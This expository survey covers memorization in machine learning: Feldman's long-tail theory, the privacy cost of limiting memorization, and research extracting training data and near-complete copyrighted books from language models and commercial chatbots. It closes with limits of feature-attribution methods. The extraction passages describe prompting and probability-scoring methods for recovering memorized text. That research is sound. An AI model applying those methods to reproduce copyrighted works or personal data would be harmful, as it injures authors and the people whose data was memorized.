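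The error from not memorizing depends heavily on the prior over subpopulation frequencies. If every subpopulation behind the 8,500 single examples had a frequency of one in a billion, getting them all wrong would add less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the error rate. Memorization matters only when a substantial part of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, which may appear just once in the data but are common enough to appear again.

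The bound is about fitting the training examples, and connecting it to memorization in real networks requires two more assumptions. The first is that the learner can't use the other examples to work out a single example's label. This assumption fails if a rare bird looks enough like other birds that a network can classify it without memorizing it.

The second is that learning one photograph also changes the predictions for similar ones. Otherwise a program could store a wrong answer for every training image and do no worse on new ones. If the effect is only partial, the extra error that Feldman's theorem attributes to not memorizing shrinks in proportion. He proves that the effect is strong for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions, and argues that deep networks probably behave similarly.

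### Why a learner also memorizes useless examples

A learner can't save effort by memorizing only the single examples that will help later, because it can't tell which ones those are. In one prior that Feldman also uses, with a training set of 1,000 examples, half the data come from 500 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half come from 500,000 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a million. A single example could come from either group.

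On average, the training set contains 184 single examples of the first kind and 500 of the second. Memorizing the 184 improves accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, while memorizing the 500 improves it by at most 0.05 points. But the learner has seen each of these examples only once and has no other information about their frequency, so if it skips some to avoid the useless ones, it will also skip useful ones.

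The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. Suppose there are two classes and the labels of single examples are correct 90 percent of the time. Each given label is then the best guess, so the most accurate learner accepts all of them, including the 10 percent that are wrong. Feldman shows that rejecting a label adds to the expected error by τ multiplied by the difference between the two labels' probabilities, which here is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But if the training set contains many photographs similar to a mislabeled one, their labels reveal the mistake, and memorizing the wrong label can do harm.

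### When the whole example has to be stored

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate learner must retain details of its training examples that have nothing to do with the labels, as well as the labels themselves.

In one task, each example is a list of bits, which we can think of as black and white pixels. Each kind of picture fixes the values of some pixels and leaves the others to chance, and the learner has to name the kind. Suppose each picture has 10,000 pixels and each kind fixes 600 of them. Two pictures of the same kind agree on about 5,300 pixels, and two unrelated pictures on about 5,000, give or take 50. With one training picture of each kind, a learner can identify a new picture's kind by finding the stored picture that agrees with it on the most pixels.

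A single picture doesn't show which 600 pixels were fixed, so the learner can't pick out the ones that matter. With 1,000 kinds, comparing all the pixels gives the right answer more than 99 percent of the time, but keeping only a random half lowers accuracy to about 83 percent. The learner therefore has to store thousands of random pixels for each picture, although someone who knew the 600 fixed ones could ignore the rest.

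Brown and colleagues prove this for every way of compressing the pictures, in tasks where the pictures have barely enough fixed pixels to be recognized. Given n training examples of d bits each, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must produce a model that contains on the order of n × d bits of information about those examples. This count excludes information about the task itself, so it covers only details specific to the training set.

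A stronger result holds for a second task, in which each subpopulation has a hidden string of random bits. Each example is the beginning of one of these strings, cut off at a random point, and the learner has to predict the next bit. A later question may cut the same string off at any earlier point, so the learner needs to keep every bit it has seen. A model with close to the best possible accuracy must contain nearly all the information in a large subset of the examples.

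These theorems don't show that an attacker can extract the information in practice. But in experiments with artificial data from the picture task, Brown and colleagues queried trained classifiers and recovered, on average, more than 97 percent of the bits of single examples. Other researchers have recovered personal details from language models.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details that the learner can't separate.

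The amount a learner must store also falls as it sees more examples of each kind. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) quantifies how fast. To recognize new members of a cluster, a model needs at least a fixed amount of information about them, say one bit, and it can get this only from the training examples, which have little in common with any new one. If at most a share ρ of what the model stores about its training data also applies to a new example, it must store at least 1/ρ bits to have one useful bit.

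For clusters of normally distributed points in d dimensions, ρ is roughly n/d, where n is now the number of examples from the cluster. The model must therefore store d/n bits, up to constant factors. In 10,000 dimensions, this is on the order of 10,000 bits with one example and 100 bits with 100 examples. Simple algorithms come close to this minimum. In the picture task, the required storage falls faster, by a factor of about four with each further example, because a pixel that differs between two pictures of the same kind can't be fixed.

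Collecting more data can therefore reduce memorization, but it helps less when the tail is long. A larger dataset contains second and third examples of many subpopulations, but also the first examples of others.

### Removing the memorized images

Nobody knows the true frequencies of subpopulations in a photo collection, so researchers can't check the bound directly. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead tested whether memorized examples improve accuracy in the way the theory predicts.

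Measuring memorization by leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs for a set of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 percent of the images, so about 2,800 networks trained on any given image and about 1,200 did not. They estimated each image's memorization score by comparing how often the two groups classified it correctly. They did the same for MNIST, and for ImageNet with 2,000 networks.

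About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them from training reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images reduced it by about 2.6. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a score above 0.25. Memorization played a much smaller role on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has many examples.

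The ImageNet result shows that memorized images were useful, but not that they represented rare subpopulations. They might have been difficult images that helped the network draw better boundaries in general. To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which one memorized training image strongly affected the classification of one test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images. Of those test images, 774 depended strongly on only one training image.

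Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2 percent of the training set, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72 to 45 percent. This is good evidence for the theory, because removing images that helped the model draw better boundaries between classes would have affected many test images slightly.

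Few of the memorized CIFAR-100 images strongly affected any test image, but the theory doesn't predict that most of them would. With the Zipf figures above, only about one in eleven of the training examples that are the only one of their kind would have another of that kind among 10,000 test images.

The pairs with the strongest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, a result of how people collected the images. These pairs make up fewer than a fifth of the total, though each contributes more to the result than a weaker pair does. The other pairs usually look alike without coming from the same series. A cleaner test would remove near-duplicates before measuring the loss of accuracy. If the loss then disappeared, these experiments would no longer support the theory.

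Usynin and colleagues report that later work found the same pattern in text, where many training examples strongly affect only a few test examples.

### Two challenges

In a 2017 study, Arpit and colleagues found that some training methods make a network less able to fit random labels but barely reduce its accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't need memorization. Feldman replies that with real labels, nearly all of their networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, while test accuracy was at most 78 percent. The networks must therefore have memorized many labels. Only two of the methods left a noticeable part of the training set unfitted, and with those two, test accuracy fell as the ability to fit random labels fell. A network that matched the accuracy of the best ones on a dataset with a long tail, but had low memorization scores, would be a real counterexample.

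Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that the theory puts unusual but valid examples in the same category as errors. They want training methods to keep the valid examples and suppress the errors, and they describe a proposed way to tell the two apart, based on models agreeing more about valid rare examples than about outliers.

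This doesn't contradict Feldman's theorem, because the learner in his model knows only how often each subpopulation appeared and with which labels. Real photographs contain more information, so a person can see that a dog labeled "bus" is a mistake, and a network trained on other data might detect it too. But checking labels solves only part of the problem, because a correctly labeled photograph may still show something that will never come up again, and no one can tell that by looking at it.

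### What differential privacy costs

**Differential privacy** guarantees that changing one person's data barely changes the probability that a training method produces any given model. In the strict form, changing one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. A looser form adds a small probability δ to this limit.

This guarantee directly limits memorization. Suppose a photograph is the only one of its kind, and the rest of the data leave ten labels equally likely. For any fixed training set, the model's probabilities of predicting each of the ten labels add up to 1, so they average 0.1. Changing the photograph's label in the training set to "cat" can raise the probability that the model predicts "cat" by a factor of at most e^ε, and the same is true of the other labels. So on average, the model predicts the label it was given with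 probability at most e^ε/10.

With ε = 1 this is 27 percent, so the model gets at least 73 percent of such examples wrong. In the Zipf example with 8,500 single examples, that lowers accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. The bound is less informative for weaker privacy guarantees, which have a larger ε. With 10 classes it disappears when ε exceeds about 2.3, because e^ε/10 is then greater than 1. With 100 classes it disappears at about 4.6.

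Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private training lowered models' accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST and from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers. These figures are old, and Feldman expected better methods to close part of the gap. Private training usually adds random noise at every step, which makes common patterns harder to learn too, so the theorem may not explain the whole loss.

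The examples that private models misclassify are more informative than the overall loss of accuracy. Carlini and colleagues compared examples that private models classified correctly with ones that only ordinary models got right, and found that the private models failed on outliers and atypical examples. Noise that made everything harder to learn could also produce this pattern, since unusual examples are already harder. To separate the two causes, researchers could add copies of examples that closely resemble each rare one to the training set, while keeping the same ε and the same amount of noise. If private models then classified the rare subpopulations nearly as well as ordinary models do, a shortage of examples would explain most of the lost accuracy.

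Brown and colleagues point out that the examples a learner most needs to memorize are also the most likely to be sensitive, because they are unique members of small subpopulations. For example, if a hospital has only one patient with a rare combination of symptoms, the model can't learn much from that patient's record without revealing something about it.

### Why small groups lose more

Limiting memorization reduces accuracy most where examples are scarce. Feldman calculates the loss in accuracy for two groups that each have ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies. One group has 50,000 training examples and the other has 10,000. If no example's memorization score can exceed 0.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.8, the larger group loses 1.5 percentage points and the smaller one loses 3.5.

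A group can also lose more because it is more varied. A group with 50,000 examples but 25,000 subpopulations loses 3.1 points. In both cases the training method treats every example the same way, and the difference comes from how many subpopulations have only one or a few examples.

Experiments support the direction of this prediction. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found in 2019 that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for groups with less data. Hooker and colleagues later found similar differences when they compressed models, which also limits how much a model can store.

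Feldman suggests using a weaker privacy guarantee for the groups that would lose the most accuracy, if the extra risk to their members is acceptable, so that their predictions are as good as everyone else's. Collecting more data from these groups can improve their predictions without weakening their privacy. In his example, increasing the smaller group's data from 10,000 to 50,000 examples would reduce its accuracy loss from 3.5 points to 1.5 with the same limit on memorization.

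## Training data recovered from language models

Brown and colleagues proved that an accurate learner sometimes has to store details of its training examples, but not that anyone can recover them. Researchers can often recover training data from the outputs of language models, a process they call extraction, and have obtained personal information, poems and almost complete novels this way. But the text that is easiest to extract has usually appeared in the training data many times, while the theorems concern examples that appear once, so these extractions may have little to do with the theorems.

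### Size, repetition and context

The first large study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers identified by hand about 600 memorized passages from the model's 40 gigabytes of training text. This is a minimum, because they could find only what the model happened to produce.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, searched more systematically. They gave a model passages from its training data with the last 50 tokens removed, and checked whether its continuation matched those tokens exactly. A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 tokens are roughly 25 to 38 words. By this test, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorized at least 1 percent of its training data.

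Larger models memorized more. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages extracted by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when they appeared more often in the training data or when the prompt was longer. GPT-J completed 33 percent of the sample when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 percent when prompted with 450.

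Some passages, such as a sequence of numbers, are easy to complete without having seen them. To account for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a version of GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. It completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a model of similar size that had been trained on them.

Researchers recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT by spending $200 on queries (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). The longest passage had over 4,000 characters. Some passages were complete poems, but others were alphabetical lists of countries or standard copyright notices, so the total is a poor measure of how much distinctive text ChatGPT had memorized.

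### Whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, estimate that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose parameters anyone can download, memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3. Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of the model's training data. Despite this low average, the model had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

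With access to a model's parameters, researchers can calculate the probability that it will produce a passage, without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the text before it. Even if every token has a probability of 90 percent, the probability of 50 in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. They tested passages starting every ten characters in each book and calculated the book's coverage, the share of its text inside at least one extracted passage.

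They tested 200 books on 14 models. The table shows coverage for two of the books, with a stricter minimum probability of 1 percent.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on Books3. The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size alone can't explain why one memorized so much more of *Harry Potter*. For both, coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books, even at the lower minimum of 0.1 percent. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, partly because they suspected popular books would be memorized more, so the sample probably overstates how common heavy memorization is in Books3.

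Each test supplied 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't mean a model can produce a whole book. However, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also obtained a nearly perfect copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from the book's first few words.

Users of commercial systems can't see these probabilities, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, compared long outputs with the books themselves. They supplied only the opening of each book, then looked for runs of matching words in the output. They joined runs separated by small differences and kept only stretches with at least 100 matching words. The share recovered is the total number of words in these stretches divided by the length of the book. Retelling the plot doesn't count, so GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones* even though it continued the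 book with similar characters and scenes.

In August and September 2025, the researchers tried to extract thirteen books from four systems. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They also recovered at least 94 percent of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude. Most attempts on books still under copyright recovered 10 percent or less. The researchers recovered none of a fourteenth book, a control published after the systems were trained.

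These figures come from the best runs, and the settings differed, so they can't be used to rank the four systems. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, so the figures don't represent typical books. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0 percent partly reflects its safeguards rather than what it had memorized.

### When does a match show memorization?

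A model can also reproduce text that was not in its training data, most simply when a user puts a sentence in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorization. The method worked for a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark that a basketball player made at the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

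They argue that a match is evidence of memorization only if the same procedure rarely succeeds on comparable text from outside the training data, a test they call a matched comparison. They ran one such comparison on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the training data ended and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it ended. They then gave the model 50 tokens of each passage to continue.

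When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model matched 7.54 percent of the passages from its training data. It also matched 1.84 percent of the newer passages, which gives the false positive rate. About a quarter of the matches in the training data would therefore have occurred without memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The 0.04 percent came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

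A finer test compares the probabilities a model assigns to training passages with those it assigns to unseen passages. To accept one false alarm in 1,000 with 5,000 unseen passages, we set the cut-off at the fifth-highest probability among them and count a training passage as memorized only if its probability is higher. Another unseen passage chosen in the same way is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 5,001, so it exceeds the cut-off with probability 5/5,001, or about one in 1,000.

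After subtracting the expected false alarms, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that OLMo had memorized 2.64 percent of the 50-token continuations and 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones. The raw match rate was higher for the 10-token continuations, because short continuations are often easy to guess.

Researchers compared four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same writers. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a later novel in the series. They removed its quotations from older works such as "The Raven", which the model had probably seen, and took the highest probability the model gave any remaining passage as the cut-off for memorization. The cut-offs for the four pairs ranged from 10^-27 to 10^-21. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of *We Were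 Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

Much of this text would never appear in practice. Someone would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10^-21. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out exactly, or 18.7 percent if up to five tokens may differ. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

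The comparison depends on how closely the control book matches the book being tested. The ideal control for the existing Sherlock Holmes stories would be a new one by Arthur Conan Doyle, which is impossible to obtain. Researchers also can't estimate a false alarm rate from a single control book. They get only its highest value, which another control might exceed. But when the researchers raised the cut-off for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000, 55.6 percent of the book still passed, so a slightly unsuitable control would not explain the result.

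Earlier studies that used 50-token continuations hold up well under this criticism. The minimum of 0.1 percent that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used is far above anything the control books reached. Studies that count short matches are more vulnerable. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes one such study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that modified commercial models could reproduce up to 85 or 90 percent of a book.

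In that study, the models received a summary of each excerpt and produced 100 outputs per excerpt. A word in the book counted as reproduced if it belonged to a run of five or more words that matched any output. Five words such as "two cups on the table" could match by chance, and a model could also assemble a match from names and phrases in the summary. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported coverage was 20 to 51 percent even though no output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its own excerpt.

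Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are genuine extraction, and thinks it plausible that such models have memorized a great deal. But Cooper objects that nobody can tell how much of the 85 or 90 percent is genuine. Cooper is not a neutral judge, having helped develop the competing measures. Running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained would test the objection. If coverage were close to zero, most of the objection would no longer hold.

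### Memorization in court

Cooper published the criticism because people considering copyright lawsuits had asked about using the study as evidence. Courts have to decide whether a model's outputs copy a protected work, and sometimes whether the model itself contains a copy.

Authors sued Anthropic and Meta, and in the first two US rulings the judges found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors presented compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was among those who sued Meta. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues later found coverage below 0.4 percent for that book in every model, so the evidence about *Harry Potter* would not have helped him. Average rates of memorization are of limited use in court because copyright claims generally concern particular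 works.

GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and their memorization inside GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unauthorized copies. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, it did not matter to the court that the model stores the lyrics only as probability values. The court also refused to apply an exception for text and data mining, because it covers temporary analysis and not lasting copies.

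Users could get long, nearly verbatim passages of a song's lyrics by asking for them by title, and both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the court ruled out coincidence because the matching text was so long and complex. The dispute over matched comparisons therefore had little bearing on this case, but it could be decisive in a case where the matches are short or the developer denies having used the work.

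OpenAI has appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that the company says the ruling misunderstands how models work. According to OpenAI, models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that someone can simply retrieve. The extraction studies support this description for most training text, but it fits poorly with a model that can produce all of *Harry Potter*.

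In July 2026, the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, whose model generates music, and held the company liable for damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court again treated memorization in the model as copying, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) notes that the decision contradicts a UK ruling in a case between Getty, a picture agency, and Stability AI.

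If other courts follow the Munich ruling, blocking memorized text in a chatbot's answers would not be enough to comply with copyright law, because the model would still contain the copy. Developers would have to prevent memorization during training, and they would need to know whether this makes models less accurate.

### Does accuracy require this memorization?

Extraction studies don't measure the effect that Feldman's theorem describes. His definition of memorization compares models trained with and without a given example. Carlini and colleagues consider this impractical for large language models because it takes hundreds or thousands of training runs. A matched comparison instead tests one model on different passages. It can show that the model memorized a passage, but not that the model would predict other text less well without it.

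Feldman's theorem also doesn't explain the effect of repetition. Under the theorem, a learner may have to memorize an example because it is the only one of its kind the learner has seen, but Carlini and colleagues found that the models they studied rarely memorized text that appeared just once. A thousand copies of a poem all contain the same details, so they don't give a model a thousand different examples to generalize from.

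Memorizing repeated text can still improve a model's accuracy on new documents from the same source as its training data. Suppose a poem appears in 1,000 of a billion training documents. About one in a million new documents will also contain the poem, and a model that has memorized it will predict those documents better. If developers also remove duplicates from the test data, most of this advantage disappears. So whether accuracy requires memorizing the poem depends on whether developers want a model that can recite it.

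Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, prevents some memorization. Carlini and colleagues compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same collection of web pages with and without duplicates. Among passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, the models memorized 3.6 percent without deduplication and 1.2 percent with it. Deduplication did not help with passages repeated more than about 100 times, perhaps because it missed copies with small differences.

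The comparison measured memorization but not accuracy. However, Lee and colleagues, who had trained these models, titled their 2021 paper *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. If the title is right, developers can remove about two-thirds of this memorization without losing accuracy, and Feldman's theorem doesn't explain why the models memorized that portion.

Evidence on filtering is weaker. Meta removed duplicates from the training data for its OPT models and left out some of the sources used to train GPT-J. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of GPT-J's training data than a 125-million-parameter model trained on all of it. Carlini and colleagues did not have OPT's training data, so they could not tell whether careful selection had prevented memorization or OPT had memorized other text instead.

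How much training data can be recovered also depends on the type of model. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that fill in missing tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. These models revealed much less memorized personal information than conventional ones. But the paper also proved, under a plausible assumption, that the same model becomes more likely to reproduce a training passage word for word when it fills in fewer tokens at each step. So a low extraction rate can reflect how a model generates text rather than how much it has stored.

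Private training comes closest to what the theorems forbid, because it limits each example's influence. Carlini and colleagues say that it generally makes models less useful and slower to train, and that it doesn't stop them from memorizing heavily repeated text. The accuracy losses Feldman cites are for image classifiers and don't carry over to language models.

Once-seen text is rare among extracted passages, but that doesn't refute the theorems either. Feldman's theorem requires a learner to get the label of a rare example right, which for a language model means predicting the next token. A model could learn an obscure fact from one document without being able to recite the document. Extraction also misses much of what a model has memorized, as the figures for *The Da Vinci Code* show. And Carlini and colleagues found little memorization of once-seen text in small models, but expected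 much larger ones to memorize many passages that appear only a handful of times.

By contrast, *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports that small test models memorized less when they were trained on more data. This would follow from the theorems if the extra data contained more examples of each rare kind. It would also happen if a model of fixed size had less room for each passage.

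A better test would start from carefully deduplicated data. Researchers could train several models on different random halves of the documents and compare their predictions on new documents about the same rare subjects. If a model did worse mainly on subjects whose only training document it had missed, that would show that single documents matter for accuracy. To show that memorizing them matters, the researchers would also have to limit memorization while keeping the documents, and find the same drop in accuracy.

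## Why feature attributions can fail to describe a model

Extraction can show what a model has stored, but not how it reaches a particular decision. To explain decisions, developers often use **feature attribution**, which gives each input feature a number meant to represent its contribution to the model's output. A bank might use it when it has to tell an applicant why its model turned down a loan, and a hospital might use it to check that its model relies on the bones in an X-ray and not a tag in the corner.

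People had noticed for years that feature attributions could mislead. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at several tasks people use them for.

### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients compute

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and debt, and gives an applicant a score of 80 when the average score is 50. SHAP divides the difference of 30 between the two features. It fixes some features at the applicant's values, draws the rest from typical data, and averages the model's output. Suppose the average is 60 with only income fixed and 55 with only debt fixed. Fixing income adds 10 if it comes first and 25 if it comes after debt, so income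 gets the mean, 17.5. Fixing debt adds 5 if it comes first and 20 if it comes after income, so debt gets 12.5. With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be fixed.

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. A feature's attribution is the change in its value multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line. Suppose a model multiplies two features, a and b, and the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The slope with respect to a is b, which averages 1.5 along the line, so a gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. Likewise, b gets 3 × 1 = 3.

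Both methods are **complete**, meaning the attributions add up to the output minus a baseline value, which for SHAP is the average output. In the examples, 17.5 + 12.5 = 80 − 50 and 3 + 3 = 6 − 0. Both methods are also **linear**, so if a lender averages two models' scores, each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions in the two models.

These are sensible rules for dividing up a total, but users often want to know how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, whether the model relies on a **spurious feature** (one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it), or what an applicant could change to get a different decision, which researchers call algorithmic recourse.

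### One feature and two models

Suppose two models each take a single feature, whose baseline is 0 and whose actual value is 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. Model A's output rises steadily and is still rising at the actual value. Model B's output rises three times as fast, peaks at 2 when the feature is two-thirds, then falls at the same rate and is still falling at the actual value.

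With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. This attribution does not determine the slope, since raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 but lowers B's to 0.7. If the feature is income and the output is a credit score, an applicant who takes the attribution to mean "more income would help" is right about A but wrong about B.

A third model's output could peak at 2 and fall back to 0 at the input. The feature's attribution would then be 0, even though the output depends heavily on the feature.

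Much simpler functions cause the same problem. Suppose the output is the square of a feature whose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The values 0.9 and −0.9 get the same attribution from SHAP, but raising the feature increases the output in the first case and decreases it in the second. Someone who uses the attribution's sign to predict whether raising the feature will increase or decrease the output will therefore be wrong half the time.

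### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues show that looking at all the attributions together, or interpreting them more cleverly, would not help. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. For example, one hypothesis is that a little more income would raise the applicant's score, and the other is that it would lower it. A rule uses the attributions to choose between them. Its true positive rate is how often it outputs "raise" when the score would rise, and its false positive rate is how often it does so when the score would fall.

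The theorem applies to any complete and linear attribution method and any moderately rich class of models. It shows that no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a true positive rate above its worst false positive rate. A coin that comes up "raise" 70 percent of the time does equally well, since both of its rates are 70 percent.

"Moderately rich" means roughly that the class contains functions whose shape far from the input can vary without affecting their shape near it. Neural networks easily meet this condition. To see why it is enough, take two models that are each a sum of curves, one per feature. Near the applicant, the first model's output rises with income and the second's falls. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give income the height of its curve at the applicant's income minus that curve's baseline value. We can bend the two income curves far away from the applicant until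 these differences are equal, and use the same curves in both models for all the other features. Both models then produce identical attributions, so any rule based on them will give the answer "raise" equally often for both. The rule's error rate on the second model therefore equals its accuracy on the first.

This worst-case theorem shows that nobody can rely on SHAP to answer these questions without knowing more about the model. It doesn't show that SHAP is always as bad as guessing, and the attributions might happen to give the right answers for a lender's actual model.

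Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained models. They compared true and false positive rates across all possible cut-offs and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. So the difficult cases aren't just artificial curves, although these tests can't show how common such cases are among the models that banks and hospitals use.

One alternative to feature attribution is to define the question precisely and test the model directly. To find out whether an extra $5,000 of income would change a decision, a lender can enter the higher income and run the model once. Questions about combinations of changes can take many more runs, since ten features that can each go up or down allow 1,024 combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number. Testing every combination is practical for a credit model with few features, but not for the individual pixels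 of a photograph. Still, the information is available to anyone who can run the model, which was not true of the values behind a person's behavior.

### Maps that ignored the model

Some earlier failures were more basic than those the theorem describes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly used. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, starting from the top layer. In another, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95 percent of them. A map that describes what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

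Plain gradients, which give each pixel the local slope of the output, and GradCAM, which uses slopes in a late layer of the network, both passed the test. Their maps changed when the network's parameters were randomized. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative slopes, hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

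After randomization, the signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions no longer matched the original ones, but the outline of a bird was still visible. This is partly because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from a baseline. When the baseline is a black image, black pixels get an attribution of zero whatever the network computes. A white digit on a black background will therefore stand out, and someone looking at the map could easily think the network had found it.

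Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that some of these failures may come from the tasks rather than the methods. If the only object in a picture is a bird, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to the bird's pixels, and similar maps would be correct. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes a revised test that combines several objects or parts of objects in one image. The same paper applied the original kind of test to object detectors, and explanations of one, EfficientDet-D0, passed. So the tests can show that a map doesn't depend on the model in a given task, but one failure isn't enough to reject the method in general.

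Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem explains little of this. Guided Backpropagation is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Looking for a spurious feature

Whether attributions reveal spurious features matters more in practice, because a model that relies on such features can do well in tests and fail in a new hospital. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with a known flaw by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it predict that class more than 85 percent of the time.

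When the researchers knew which signal to look for and used images that contained it, the attributions highlighted the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. When they used ordinary images without the signal, as someone unaware of it would, the attributions for flawed and sound models were too similar to tell apart reliably. The methods also wrongly highlighted the signal in models that didn't use it.

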